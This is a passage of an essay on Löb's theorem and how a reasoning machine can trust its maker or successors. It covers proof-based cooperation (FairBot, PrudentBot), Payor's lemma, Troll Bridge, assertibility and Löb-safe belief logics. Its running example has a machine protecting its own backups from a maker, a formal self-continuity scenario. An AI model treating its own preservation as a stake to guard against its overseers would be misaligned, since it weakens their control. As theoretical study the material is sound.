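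Barasz and colleagues use a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. FairBot cannot be exploited as long as PA is sound, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch reports putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom at first gave the wrong answer. The programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. Let one FairBot belong to the machine and the other to its maker. Let A be "the machine cooperates" and B "the maker cooperates". PA proves each of these:

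1. □B → A, from the machine's code.
2. □A → B, from the maker's code.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), by D1 and D2.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that both cooperate. Each program finds its half of the proof and acts on it, which makes the proof correct. Line 4 has the same form as the teacher's advice, but both programs' code guarantees that line 4 is true.

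Although this argument shows that both cooperate, a similar one cannot show that both defect. It would need □(not B) → (not A), which says that if PA proves that the maker defects, then the machine defects. The machine's code instead makes it defect if PA does *not* prove B. To get from "PA proves not B" to "PA does not prove B", PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

### A machine and a maker with different theories

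The proof still works if the machine and the maker reason from different axioms. Suppose the machine looks for proofs in a theory T and the maker in a theory U. Their code now gives □_T B → A and □_U A → B. Lines 1 and 2 follow from these if PA also proves

□B → □_T B and □A → □_U A,

which it does if it can verify that T and U each include PA. The other lines stay the same, with the plain box still standing for provability in PA. PA therefore proves A and B, and since T and U include PA, both programs find the proofs they are looking for.

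A PA machine can cooperate in this way with a maker who reasons in ZF, even though the machine cannot prove ZF consistent. The proof uses only the fact that the maker proves everything PA proves, and no instance of □_U p → p. The same fact about the maker's strength made blanket trust inconsistent in the argument against certifying a stronger maker. Here the machine predicts what the maker will prove and reads in the code what the maker will then do, so it doesn't need to know whether the maker's other theorems are true.

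The two theories can even contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" and another that uses PA plus the true axiom "PA is consistent". They cooperate because the proof they share needs only PA.

An unsound theory is still dangerous to the program that uses it. An opponent that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction will always defect, but the FairBot whose theory implies that PA is inconsistent can prove that this opponent cooperates. That FairBot therefore cooperates and gets 0. The other player's errors are less of a threat, because if T is sound, the machine cooperates only when the maker does, whatever the maker believes. The machine cannot prove that T is sound, but it doesn't need to for this protection to hold.

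Differences in strength matter for some other designs. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot. The simplest cooperates if PA is consistent and PA also proves that its opponent cooperates. Since PA is consistent, the first condition makes no difference to what the program does. But to prove that this program cooperates, an ordinary FairBot would have to prove in PA that PA is consistent. It can't, so it defects. Other members of the family require longer chains of consistency. For any program that acts only on what is provable about its opponent's choices, and that defects against an opponent which always defects, some member of the family will fail to cooperate with it.

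*Comparing Payor & Löb* objects that this is fragile. If a reasoner considers two theories very probably sound, it should hardly care which of them it starts from, but that choice can determine whether two such programs cooperate.

### What the machine has to be able to read

The cooperation proof starts from □_U A → B, a claim about what the maker will do. For two FairBots, this claim follows from their source code. A human maker has no source code to show. Barasz and colleagues list the perfectly reliable exchange of code first among the artificial features of their setup, and they doubt that the results apply directly to people, or even to governments and companies.

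A maker could put a program in charge of one decision, such as whether to pay for the backups, and let the machine read the program. The machine's proof would then be about that program, and the maker would have to leave the decision to the program. But a maker who controls the machine's inputs could show it a FairBot and run a different program. The machine would then cooperate with a defector even though its reasoning contained no errors.

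The second requirement is a shared base theory. Barasz and colleagues ask for a theory in which Löb's theorem holds, whose theorems both players can prove, and which can prove that they can. It doesn't have to be PA. Two players who share less may fail to find the common proof, even if each has an excellent theory.

Mutual cooperation doesn't require exact copies of FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that FairBots that search for proofs also cooperate with a version that uses simulation. This version cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result, which avoids the endless regress. The maker's program therefore doesn't have to reason as the machine does, provided that the machine can prove how the maker's program responds.

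### A maker who takes advantage of trust

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake. Their example is someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect other people. The virus has "cooperated" in the sense that it could have mutated into something that would put its host in hospital and didn't, but nobody feels obliged to spread it in return.

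Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA + Con(PA) that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The second test uses a stronger theory because PA can't prove that bots like FairBot defect against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA doesn't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, and showing that PA doesn't prove it requires the assumption that PA is consistent. PA + Con(PA) includes that assumption, so it can prove that FairBot defects. If both tests used PA, two PrudentBots would fail to cooperate with each other.

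PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and cannot be exploited if PA is sound. A machine that has had b installed and cooperates with its maker no matter what would also cooperate with DefectBot, so it fails PrudentBot's second test. A maker who runs PrudentBot therefore exploits this machine but cooperates with one whose trust is conditional.

### Provers that have to stop

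The FairBots described so far can search through proofs of any length, so a search that finds nothing never ends. A usable program has to stop at some point. Critch's FairBot_k checks only proofs of up to about k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates.

This breaks the earlier argument, because Löb's theorem is about the existence of a proof of any length. From a proof that is too long, FairBot_k concludes nothing. Critch therefore proves a version with limits. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If a theory proves that, for every k,

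□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where the subscript limits the length of the proof in symbols, then there is some number beyond which the theory proves p(k) for every k.

For FairBot_k, p(k) is the statement that two copies with limit k cooperate. The proof has to fit within the limit and mention k, but writing k in binary takes only about log₂ k digits, or 30 for a limit of a billion. The limit therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof. The two programs defect if k is too small, but once it is large enough they find the proof and cooperate.

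Critch extends this to pairs of programs that need not resemble each other. Any two programs cooperate if each does so whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other cooperates, and if both limits are large enough. Each limit has to rise with the length of the opponent's code, since a proof about a program has to refer to that code.

In this setting, speed matters a little. A slow machine with a small limit may defect because it fails to find the proof. A fair maker will then defect too, even though both would have cooperated if the machine had found it.

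### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to the same kind of cooperation, which Critch presented in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a forum post from 2023. Payor's lemma states that if a machine proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The proof takes six lines, each of which the machine proves:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
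3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses neither a self-referential sentence k nor D3. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds in every "normal" modal logic, meaning any logic whose box obeys D1 and D2. Critch counts about 18 lines in a proof of cooperation that includes a proof of Löb's theorem.

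*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains the lemma with a group of people. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it will, which is a kind of trustworthiness. The assumption in line 3 is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy in this sense. Given this assumption, the lemma implies that the group cooperates.

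The members can use different theories, as long as each theory includes PA. Here □x means "every member can prove x". Each member follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the group is trustworthy". If every member can prove that the group is trustworthy, they all cooperate, which is line 3. A machine, its maker and an outside auditor could cooperate in this way. They could not certify each other's consistency in a circle, because the lemma only yields the statement x.

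For two players, Payor's idea suggests a new kind of FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would lead its opponent to cooperate:

A ↔ □(□A → B).

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, recommends this version because its reasoning is easier to follow. In the post, each step of "I imagine you imagining me" is a move to another possible world. Showing that two of the new programs cooperate takes two such moves, while the author used four for ordinary FairBots.

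However, the new program behaves exactly like the old one. If □B holds, so does □(□A → B), because B implies any conditional that ends in B. So □B gives A. Conversely, suppose A. Since A is equivalent to a statement about what is provable, D3 gives □A and then □□A. Together with □(□A → B), this gives □B. Hence A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule. *Is there only one FairBot?* reports the same equivalence and raises the question of whether other attempts would also lead back to FairBot. Payor added a similar note to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, conceding that the post's methods might be closer to Löb's theorem than he had thought.

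The lemma gives a simpler explanation of why fair programs cooperate, but in the two-player case it doesn't widen the set of makers with whom a machine can cooperate. It may be more useful for reasoners whose beliefs come in degrees. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that Löb's theorem fails for such beliefs, so an argument that avoids the theorem has a better chance of working for them.

### The troll bridge

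In a thought experiment called Troll Bridge, Löb's theorem leads an agent to distrust a troll that would have done it no harm. The agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth 10 and wading across is worth 0. The troll watches the bridge and can tell whether the agent's logic is sound. If the agent crosses by the bridge and PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Otherwise the troll does nothing.

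The agent reasons in PA and follows a simple rule. It takes the bridge if it can prove that crossing gives 10, and otherwise it wades. Let p be "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves p, and suppose that I cross.
2. I cross only if PA proves that crossing gives 10. So PA proves both that crossing gives −10 and that crossing gives 10.
3. My crossing is the result of a finite computation, which PA can check. So PA also proves that I cross.
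4. From lines 2 and 3, PA proves that I get both −10 and 10, so PA is inconsistent.
5. Then the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
6. So if PA proves p, then p is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, p.

The agent is now certain that crossing would end in disaster, so it wades. But PA is consistent, so the troll would have let it pass.

Staying off the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove PA consistent and so can't prove the bridge safe. Its certainty that the bridge would blow up is harder to defend, since one would expect it to have no opinion. Still, it has not proved anything false. Its belief that "if I cross, I get −10" keeps it from crossing, so the belief is never tested, and it is true because logic counts a conditional as true when its first half is false.

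Weighing risks doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent assigns probabilities, is certain of whatever it can prove, and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. So that it is never certain it won't cross, it also follows the rule "if the probability that I will cross is zero, cross". The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent could prove that crossing gives −10, it would expect less from the bridge than from the stream, so it could cross only because of that rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing gives −10. The same argument works if the explosion loses the agent only a millionth of a point, although almost anyone would accept that risk for a likely gain of 10.

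A maker can be in the troll's position. Suppose a machine can leave its backups with its maker or keep them on a slower disk of its own, and the maker erases the backups only if the machine's logic is inconsistent. By the same reasoning, the machine proves that it would lose the backups if it left them with its maker. The maker's power to punish bad reasoning is therefore enough to make a sound machine choose the slower disk, even though the maker would never have erased its backups.

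### Reciprocity and good will

When a machine and its maker both run FairBot, the machine correctly proves that its maker will cooperate. This is an exception to the pattern in which a machine that cannot prove its maker's reasoning sound has to take the maker's good conduct as an axiom. But the machine proves only B, that the maker cooperates in this one exchange, and B is usually weaker than b.

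If the exchange covers everything the machine's stated good depends on, b follows from B. Suppose the machine does the maker's nightly calculations, the maker pays for storage, and the backups need nothing else. Then a maker who cooperates serves the machine's good. If the backups also require that the maker not move to another building next spring, a proof that the maker will pay for storage isn't enough to prove b.

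A fair maker also differs from a kind one when cooperation fails. The fair maker stops cooperating if the machine's search limit is too small, or if a harmless difference in design keeps the maker from finding a proof. A kind maker would still look after the backups of a slow or badly designed machine. PrudentBot is even less kind, since it defects against machines that would never harm it.

The maker's reason for being fair also depends on the machine's ability to refuse to cooperate. Against a machine that runs FairBot, a maker gets 2 from mutual cooperation and at most 1 from anything else, so the maker does best by running a program that the machine can prove cooperative. But a maker who controls the machine's code can replace FairBot with CooperateBot, defect, and get 3.

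## The view that trust does not require a proof of soundness

People rely on each other's reasoning, and on their own, without first proving it sound. On this view, the Löbian obstacle comes from requiring a machine to prove that everything its maker proves is true. The machine only needs to be able to act on what its maker proves, and perhaps it can do that without such a proof. It is hard to describe how such a machine would differ from one that the obstacle stops.

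### Soundness as a belief about the world

Morgan Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that a logic consists only of symbols and rules for manipulating them. The symbols mean nothing until someone connects them to things in the world, and this connection, the "semantic map", lies outside the logic. A chess program whose rules omit castling can apply those rules correctly and still be wrong about what its opponent can do. Checking its proofs would not reveal the error, because the error is in the mismatch between its rules and the game.

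Rogers treats soundness as a claim about the semantic map. Demanding a proof of it raises a problem like Hume's problem of induction, that logic alone cannot justify our inferences about the world. Any agent that acts on its reasoning already believes, outside its logic, that what it proves is true. It should hold this belief with less than full certainty, test it, and change its axioms or semantic map if the belief turns out to be wrong.

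The belief also covers proofs that other agents find, so a PA machine that expects the conclusions of PA proofs to hold can leave the search to something faster and act on the results. Rogers concludes that this "immediately dissolves" the obstacle.

The point about semantic maps is a good one for benevolence claims, since a correct proof about the maker's program may not match what the maker does, but it does not explain the obstacle. In the comments, Rogers argues that a logic cannot state its own soundness, because the statement would have to mention the semantic map. By Tarski's theorem, this is right about the single claim that everything provable is true. But a builder who wants to switch on a successor needs only individual instances of the soundness schema, each of which is an ordinary sentence of the builder's language. Con(PA) is a claim about whole numbers, and PA cannot prove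 it however carefully someone fixes what its symbols mean.

### The dispute over what changes

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on trust between agents, raised a different objection in the comments. Rogers had written that a designer cannot turn the belief in soundness into axioms, because Löb's theorem would make the enlarged logic inconsistent. Demski pointed out that this depends on which logic the belief is about. Let L be the agent's logic. If L is sound, adding "L is sound" keeps the logic consistent and gives a stronger logic L′. Only adding "L together with this very belief is sound" makes it inconsistent. Rogers accepted the correction.

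However, the same obstacle recurs one level up in the harmless version. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use L, but not agents that share the belief on which its trust depends, including copies of itself.

Rogers replied that the other agent's beliefs don't matter as long as it hands over valid proofs in L. It could reason in any extension of L, even an inconsistent one. Demski answered that an agent can always accept a proof it can see. The obstacle concerns proofs the agent has not seen, which a successor will find and act on unsupervised.

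Demski kept asking for a description of the new agent. Rogers said that the agent's reasoning stays the same and that we stop requiring it to prove its semantic map sound. Demski found two readings of this and objected to both. If the agent may now conclude that it is sound, it is inconsistent. If the only change is that its designers have stopped worrying about the proof, it is the agent from the original paper and still declines to switch on its copy.

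They also disagreed about the word "trust". For Demski, trusting an agent means being willing to leave an important task to it. Rogers thought that a definition under which agents fail to trust themselves must be faulty. Rogers also set aside, as a separate problem, whether the other agent will act as promised. Demski later conceded that it had been unproductive to insist on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable. The thread never produced the design Demski had asked for. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since turned to agents that maximise expected utility in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

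Another commenter suggested that Rogers was defending the delegation of proof search, while Demski wanted to delegate open-ended judgement and action. That seems to me the right reading of the thread. A machine with a powerful maker faces Demski's problem, since the maker acts whether or not the machine has checked anything.

### Acting on what is provable

The missing design change may be to the rule for acting. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that may take an action only after proving a sentence A. Let A be "copying the backups to the new server loses nothing". An assistant that uses the same theory reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that A is provable (□A), but it must prove A itself before acting, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows the check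 will succeed.

An obvious remedy is to let the machine use □A to justify anything that A would justify. This makes Rogers's proposal definite, so that the machine acts as if its proofs were true but never concludes that they are. Weaver describes two cases where this isn't enough.

In one, the machine needs "for every n, A(n)" but has proved only that, for every n, it can prove A(n). No consistent theory of this kind always allows the step from the second statement to the first. For example, let A(n) be "n does not code a contradiction in my theory". The machine's theory, like ZF in the earlier example, proves every A(n) whether or not the theory is consistent. The machine can prove this, so the step would give it a proof of its own consistency.

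In the other case, the machine proves "A or □A". Either half would permit the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either half separately.

The machine also cannot ignore the word "provable" wherever it occurs. PA proves □Con(PA) → □⊥, which is Gödel's second theorem. Removing the two boxes gives Con(PA) → ⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent.

### Assertibility

Weaver adds a new predicate to the machine's language. As(p) means that p is assertible, or that p has a perfect rational justification, whatever formal system that justification might belong to. The main axioms are:

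- p → As(p), which Weaver calls "capture";
- As(p → q) → (As(p) → As(q));
- As(p or q) holds exactly when As(p) or As(q) does, and likewise for "and";
- As(for every n, p(n)) holds exactly when As(p(n)) does for every n.

The list omits "release", As(p) → p. Adopting release would mean accepting every justification as sound, including those that use release, which is circular. The system also does not assume that a sentence containing As is either true or false.

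These omissions keep the liar paradox from causing a contradiction. Take a sentence L equivalent to ¬As(L).

1. Suppose L. Then ¬As(L), by the choice of L.
2. But As(L) also follows from L, by capture.
3. So ¬L.

With release, line 3 would give ¬As(L), which is L, and the system would be inconsistent. Without release, the argument stops at line 3.

One further axiom makes all the other axioms assertible. The machine can then go through any proof line by line and show that each line is assertible. It thus proves, as a single general statement, that all its theorems are assertible:

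□p → As(p).

Here the box means provability in the whole theory, including the new axioms. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the conclusion is As(p), not p. A new rule for acting lets the machine do anything given As(p) that it could do given p. In the first hard case, the machine gets As(A(n)) for every n, and so As(for every n, A(n)). In the second, "A or □A" gives "As(A) or As(A)", which is As(A).

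Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the machine never proves As(p) for a false sentence p of arithmetic. Consistency is not enough. If the original theory is PA plus "PA proves a contradiction", the machine proves As(0 = 1), from which it can derive As(p) for every p.

So the machine can affirm in advance that whatever a second agent with the same theory proves will be assertible. It still cannot affirm that what the second agent proves will be true, or that what it does will achieve the goal. Weaver concedes that delegating action is much harder, and suggests forbidding the second agent to do anything except prove theorems for the first.

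### The button that nobody presses

The procrastination paradox, sketched earlier for a single agent, also arises when each agent has a theory of its own. Suppose there is an endless series of turns, numbered from 0, with one agent for each, and the goal is still that someone presses the button on some turn. Agent n reasons in a theory Tn that includes the soundness schema for the next agent's theory. Each agent leaves the button alone if it finds a proof, within its turn, that a later agent will press it. Otherwise it presses the button. Agent 0 can reason as follows:

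1. Agent 1 will either press the button or find a proof in T1 that a later agent will press it.
2. If agent 1 finds such a proof, a later agent will press the button, by trust in T1.
3. Either way, someone after me will press the button.

So agent 0 doesn't press the button. Agent 1 reasons in the same way about agent 2, and so on. If every agent has enough time on its turn to find this short proof, none of them ever presses the button, even though each has proved that a later one will.

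If all the agents share one theory, that theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem, which would explain the mistake. But the paradox also arises in endless chains of different, consistent theories. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an endless series extends PA and proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models, meaning they are true only of number systems with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a system, "someone presses the button on some turn" can be true because the turn is one of the extra elements, which no agent ever reaches.

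A deadline removes the paradox. If turn 100 is the last and the theories are sound, agent 100 finds no proof that a later agent will press the button. It therefore presses the button itself, so the earlier agents were right to wait.

An agent without this trust does press the button, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They note that a system that used probabilities instead of proofs ran into the paradox in almost the same form.

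### Trusting only claims that something never happens

The countdown of theories from T7 to T0 avoids the paradox, but it runs out. Fallenstein and Soares consider another partial solution more promising. It uses a chain from Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, where Tn is PA plus one axiom:

(n does not code a contradiction in ZFC) → Con(Tn+1).

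For any particular n, PA can prove the first half, so Tn proves that the next theory is consistent. PA cannot prove the first half for all n at once, since that would prove ZFC consistent. This keeps the theories from proving their own consistency.

To show that T0 is consistent, Fallenstein supposes that ZFC is inconsistent and that n is the smallest number coding a contradiction. The axiom of Tn then adds nothing, so Tn amounts to PA. The theory before it amounts to PA + Con(PA), and so on back to T0, and all of these are consistent. ZFC can carry out this argument. If T0 were inconsistent, ZFC could verify that and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. T0 is therefore consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are consistent too, and all of them are sound.

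The chain of theories never ends, and each proves slightly less than the one before. But from some point on, they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength.

As with the limited trust described earlier, a proof of consistency justifies relying on claims that something never happens, which can include "The world is never destroyed." "Someone will press the button" is not such a claim, so these agents cannot use their trust to put off pressing it.

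Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that collect a payoff between 0 and 1 on each turn and give later turns less weight, so that the weights have a finite sum. Such an agent wants to show that a new plan earns at least as much in total as its default. This is true exactly when, for every pair of times, the new plan's earnings up to the first time, plus the most it could still earn after that, are at least the default's earnings up to the second. If a program can compute the payoffs and weights, it can check any counterexample, so the claim is of the kind the agent can trust. The agent can therefore rely on some promises to help, but only if it cares less and less about the distant future.

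### An unknown number that runs down

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe another construction, called parametric polymorphism. Start with PA and add a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the axioms leave open. Then add, for every property p,

κ > 0 → (□p(κ) → p(κ − 1)).

If κ is above 0 and this theory proves something about κ, then that is also true of the number just below κ. The box stands for provability in the theory with these axioms included. For a sentence p that doesn't mention κ, the axiom reduces to κ > 0 → (□p → p). The theory can't prove κ > 0. If it could, it would prove □p → p for every such p, which would make it inconsistent.

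The axioms are true whatever number κ is:

1. If κ is 0, they hold trivially.
2. Suppose they hold when κ is n. Then so does everything the theory proves. If it proves p(κ), p(n) is true.
3. This is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1, so they hold then too.

Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that its action keeps the backups safe for the next κ turns. It considers switching on an exact copy of itself, and it can prove that the backups will survive the one turn this takes. If κ is 0, there is nothing more to show. If κ is above 0, the agent knows that the copy will act only if it can prove that the backups are safe for κ turns, and the trust axiom lets the agent conclude from this that they are safe for κ − 1 turns. Adding the handover turn gives κ, so the agent may switch on the copy. The copy and every later agent can use the same argument about their own successors.

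Each act of trust thus shortens the assurance by one turn, but the line of agents can continue indefinitely. Because the theorems hold for every value of κ, the backups are in fact safe for any number of turns, though the agents cannot prove this within the theory. The agents also cannot all put off pressing the button. Any statement that the theory proves and that does not mention κ is true, so if an agent proves that a later agent will press the button, one will.

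The construction lets an agent trust an equal, which the original agent could not do, but κ has no clear meaning. The agent must treat κ as a definite number while never concluding that it is above 0. It is hard to see what evidence or argument would lead a rational agent to believe this.

Weaver combines a similar device with assertibility. The agents have numbers κ1, κ2 and so on, each smaller by one than the number before. The first agent may act if it proves that achieving the goal is assertible κ1 times over, meaning assertibly assertible and so on, for κ1 layers. The second needs only κ2 layers. Trusting the second agent's proof adds one layer, which gives the first agent the κ1 layers it needs. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, but any one proof uses only finitely many of these numbers, so introducing them creates no contradiction. Weaver suggests picturing κ1 as some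 unspecified, very large number.

This version does not rule out procrastination. Its derivation works for any goal, including "someone presses the button", whether the second agent presses the button or switches on a third. Every agent in the line could therefore be justified in leaving the button to the next. If κ1 were an ordinary number, the layers would eventually run out and some agent would need a direct proof that the goal is achieved, but the axioms prevent the layers from running out.

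### The price of trusting a stronger maker

These repairs suit agents whose successors use the same theory or a slightly weaker one. Suppose instead that a maker who reasons in ZF tells a PA machine that moving its backups is safe. The maker's proof uses infinite sets in ways the machine cannot reproduce.

Rogers's agent accepts PA proofs from anyone, but this isn't a PA proof, so the machine would need a separate belief that ZF is reliable. It could test that belief against the claims by its maker that it can check. But the consistent maker who wrongly believes that ZF is inconsistent gets every finite calculation right, so a perfect record would not expose the error.

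A designer could add an axiom that all of the maker's axioms are assertible, which would let the machine act on the maker's theorems without believing them. If the maker is the one who is wrong about ZF, blanket trust would make the machine inconsistent, whereas assertibility would keep its beliefs consistent. But the machine would also prove that a contradiction is assertible, which would permit it to take any action, so assertibility is hardly safer than blanket trust.

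Fallenstein's chain runs in the wrong direction for this purpose, because each theory proves everything the next one does. The designer would have to add the maker's consistency as an axiom, which is the limited trust described earlier. This trust requires the least of the maker, and the claims it covers include the comparisons of discounted payoffs.

Parametric polymorphism requires the maker to reason in the machine's own theory, including κ, which no human maker is likely to do. A designer could instead write trust axioms for a stronger theory, but the argument that the trust axioms are true would then depend on the maker's axioms being true.

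The simplest of these measures is Weaver's advice to let the trusted agent think but not act. A builder can follow it by giving an assistant no access to controls. A machine cannot restrict a maker who owns the server in the same way. The machine can refuse to act on a proof it doesn't accept, but the maker can move the backups without offering a proof.

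## The view that a reflective machine needs a different logic of belief

Under most of the repairs in the previous section, a machine still believes what it can prove. Philosophers and game theorists usually model belief without mentioning proofs. They write Bp for "the agent believes p" and Kp for "the agent knows p", and choose axioms for B and K that seem right for an ideal reasoner. Under the usual axioms, an agent believes that its own beliefs are consistent, which a consistent Löbian machine never does. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that these axioms fail for any agent that can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements.

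### The standard axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* sets out the main principles, which have traditional one-character names:

- K, or closure: an agent that believes p → q and believes p also believes q.
- D, or consistency: the agent never believes a contradiction.
- T, or truth: whatever the agent knows is true.
- 4, or positive introspection: an agent that believes p believes that it believes p.
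- 5, or negative introspection: an agent that does not believe p believes that it does not believe p.

All the axioms except T apply to both belief and knowledge. (The axiom K is unrelated to the operator K.) The logic S4 has the axioms K, T and 4; S5 has K, T and 5; and KD45 has the four in its name. All three also have the rule of necessitation, so the agent believes or knows every theorem of its logic.

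Many writers use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. The disputed axioms are the introspection axioms, 4 and 5. Jaakko Hintikka accepted 4 and rejected 5 in a 1962 book, and Timothy Williamson has argued against 4 for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation.

With B in place of the box, necessitation, K and 4 are the three conditions behind Löb's theorem. The proof also needs a self-referential sentence, which these conditions do not supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) explains that ordinary modal logic has no equivalent of the diagonal lemma, so S4, S5 and KD45 are consistent as usually stated.

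Ahrenbach thinks a logic for human-like agents has to allow self-referential sentences, because people understand remarks like "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2." Game theorists already use them to define common knowledge, saying that p is common knowledge if p is true and everyone knows that p is common knowledge. Another reason, given by Perlis (1988) in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, is that a reasoner needs a self-referential language to represent to itself that it has a false belief.

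### How self-reference makes them inconsistent

Once self-referential sentences are allowed, KD45 fails in three lines:

1. ¬B⊥, by D.
2. B⊥ → ⊥, which is line 1 rewritten.
3. ⊥, by Löb's theorem.

By necessitation, the agent also believes line 1, so it believes in its own consistency.

S4 fails even faster. Axiom T gives Kp → p for every p, and Löb's theorem then gives p, whatever p is. S5 doesn't list 4 among its axioms, but proves it:

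1. p → ¬K¬p, by T.
2. ¬K¬p → K¬K¬p, by 5.
3. Kp → K¬K¬Kp, from lines 1 and 2 with Kp in place of p.
4. ¬K¬Kp → Kp, by 5.
5. Kp → KKp, from lines 3 and 4 by necessitation and closure.

S5 therefore contains S4 and fails in the same way.

A KD45 agent is also conceited, in Smullyan's sense of believing Bp → p for every p. If it believes p, it believes Bp → p, because p implies that conditional. If it doesn't believe p, then by axiom 5 it believes ¬Bp, which also implies the conditional. So dropping D would not help much, since by Löb's theorem the agent would still believe every sentence.

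### The two Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach keeps self-reference, closure and necessitation, and drops positive introspection (axiom 4). He must also drop negative introspection for knowledge, because it implies 4 when combined with T, the axiom that whatever is known is true. He refuses to give up T on the grounds that false knowledge would go against the whole history of Western philosophy.

Both of his systems have closure for belief and knowledge, necessitation, T for knowledge, D for belief, and the axiom Kp → Bp, that an agent believes whatever it knows. They differ in one further axiom:

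- Reasonable Belief: Bp → ¬B¬Kp. An agent that believes p does not believe that it fails to know p.
- Supported Belief: Bp → ¬K¬Kp. An agent that believes p does not know that it fails to know p.

Ahrenbach presents Supported Belief as the weaker axiom, but the two systems have the same theorems. An agent can't know the sentence "p, but I don't know p", because it would then both know p and, by T, not know p. This is a theorem, so by necessitation the agent knows that it doesn't know the sentence. By Supported Belief, the agent then doesn't believe the sentence. It therefore never believes both p and ¬Kp, which is Reasonable Belief.

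Without positive introspection, the proof of Löb's theorem in the first section stops at line 5. Ahrenbach also gives a possible-worlds counterexample, in which an agent believes whatever holds in every world it considers possible. Suppose an agent in world w considers only world v possible. In v, p is false, and the agent again considers only v possible. Then the agent doesn't believe p in v, so Bp → p holds there. The agent in w therefore believes Bp → p but doesn't believe p.

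Ahrenbach argues that these logics suit human-like agents, but he offers no data. He calls negative introspection clearly invalid for humans, and thinks a modest agent shouldn't believe that all its beliefs amount to knowledge. *Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief* (2020) offers independent support for dropping axiom 4. Mary can believe that it is raining without having a belief about that belief, so "Mary believes it is raining but doesn't believe that she believes it" can be true. But Ahrenbach keeps closure and necessitation, which together make an agent believe every logical consequence of its beliefs, and no human does that.

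### A machine that thinks it is right about its maker

Suppose a designer wants a machine to believe "my maker is good, and I am right to believe so". Let b be "my maker is good". The clause "I am right to believe so" can be read as "I believe b, and b is true", so the whole belief is B(b and Bb).

Under KD45, the designer only has to install b, the proposition that the machine's maker is good. By positive introspection the machine then believes Bb, and by closure it believes b ∧ Bb. Even before the designer installs anything, the machine believes Bb → b, that if it believes its maker is good, then its maker is good. This conditional is harmless in the ordinary modal language, but if the language allows self-reference, it follows by Löb's theorem that the machine believes b. The same argument works for ¬b, so the machine also believes that its maker is not good.

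In the Löb-safe logic, installing b gives the machine no belief about whether it believes b. Asked whether its maker is good, it would say yes. Asked whether it believes so, it might have no answer. It would not say no, however. By Reasonable Belief, a machine that believes b doesn't believe that it fails to know b. Failing to believe b implies failing to know it, so the machine doesn't believe that it fails to believe b either:

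Bb → ¬B¬Bb.

The machine therefore never believes "b, but I don't believe b", a kind of sentence named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) shows that the logics KD45 and S5 also rule out this belief.

The designer can install Bb as a second belief, but the machine then has no belief about whether it believes Bb, and each further level needs another installed belief. In return, the designer can safely install the conditional Bb → b alone. When the engineer in the first section did this, the machine proved b, but here b doesn't follow, as the two-world counterexample shows.

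### Whether the new logics survive self-reference

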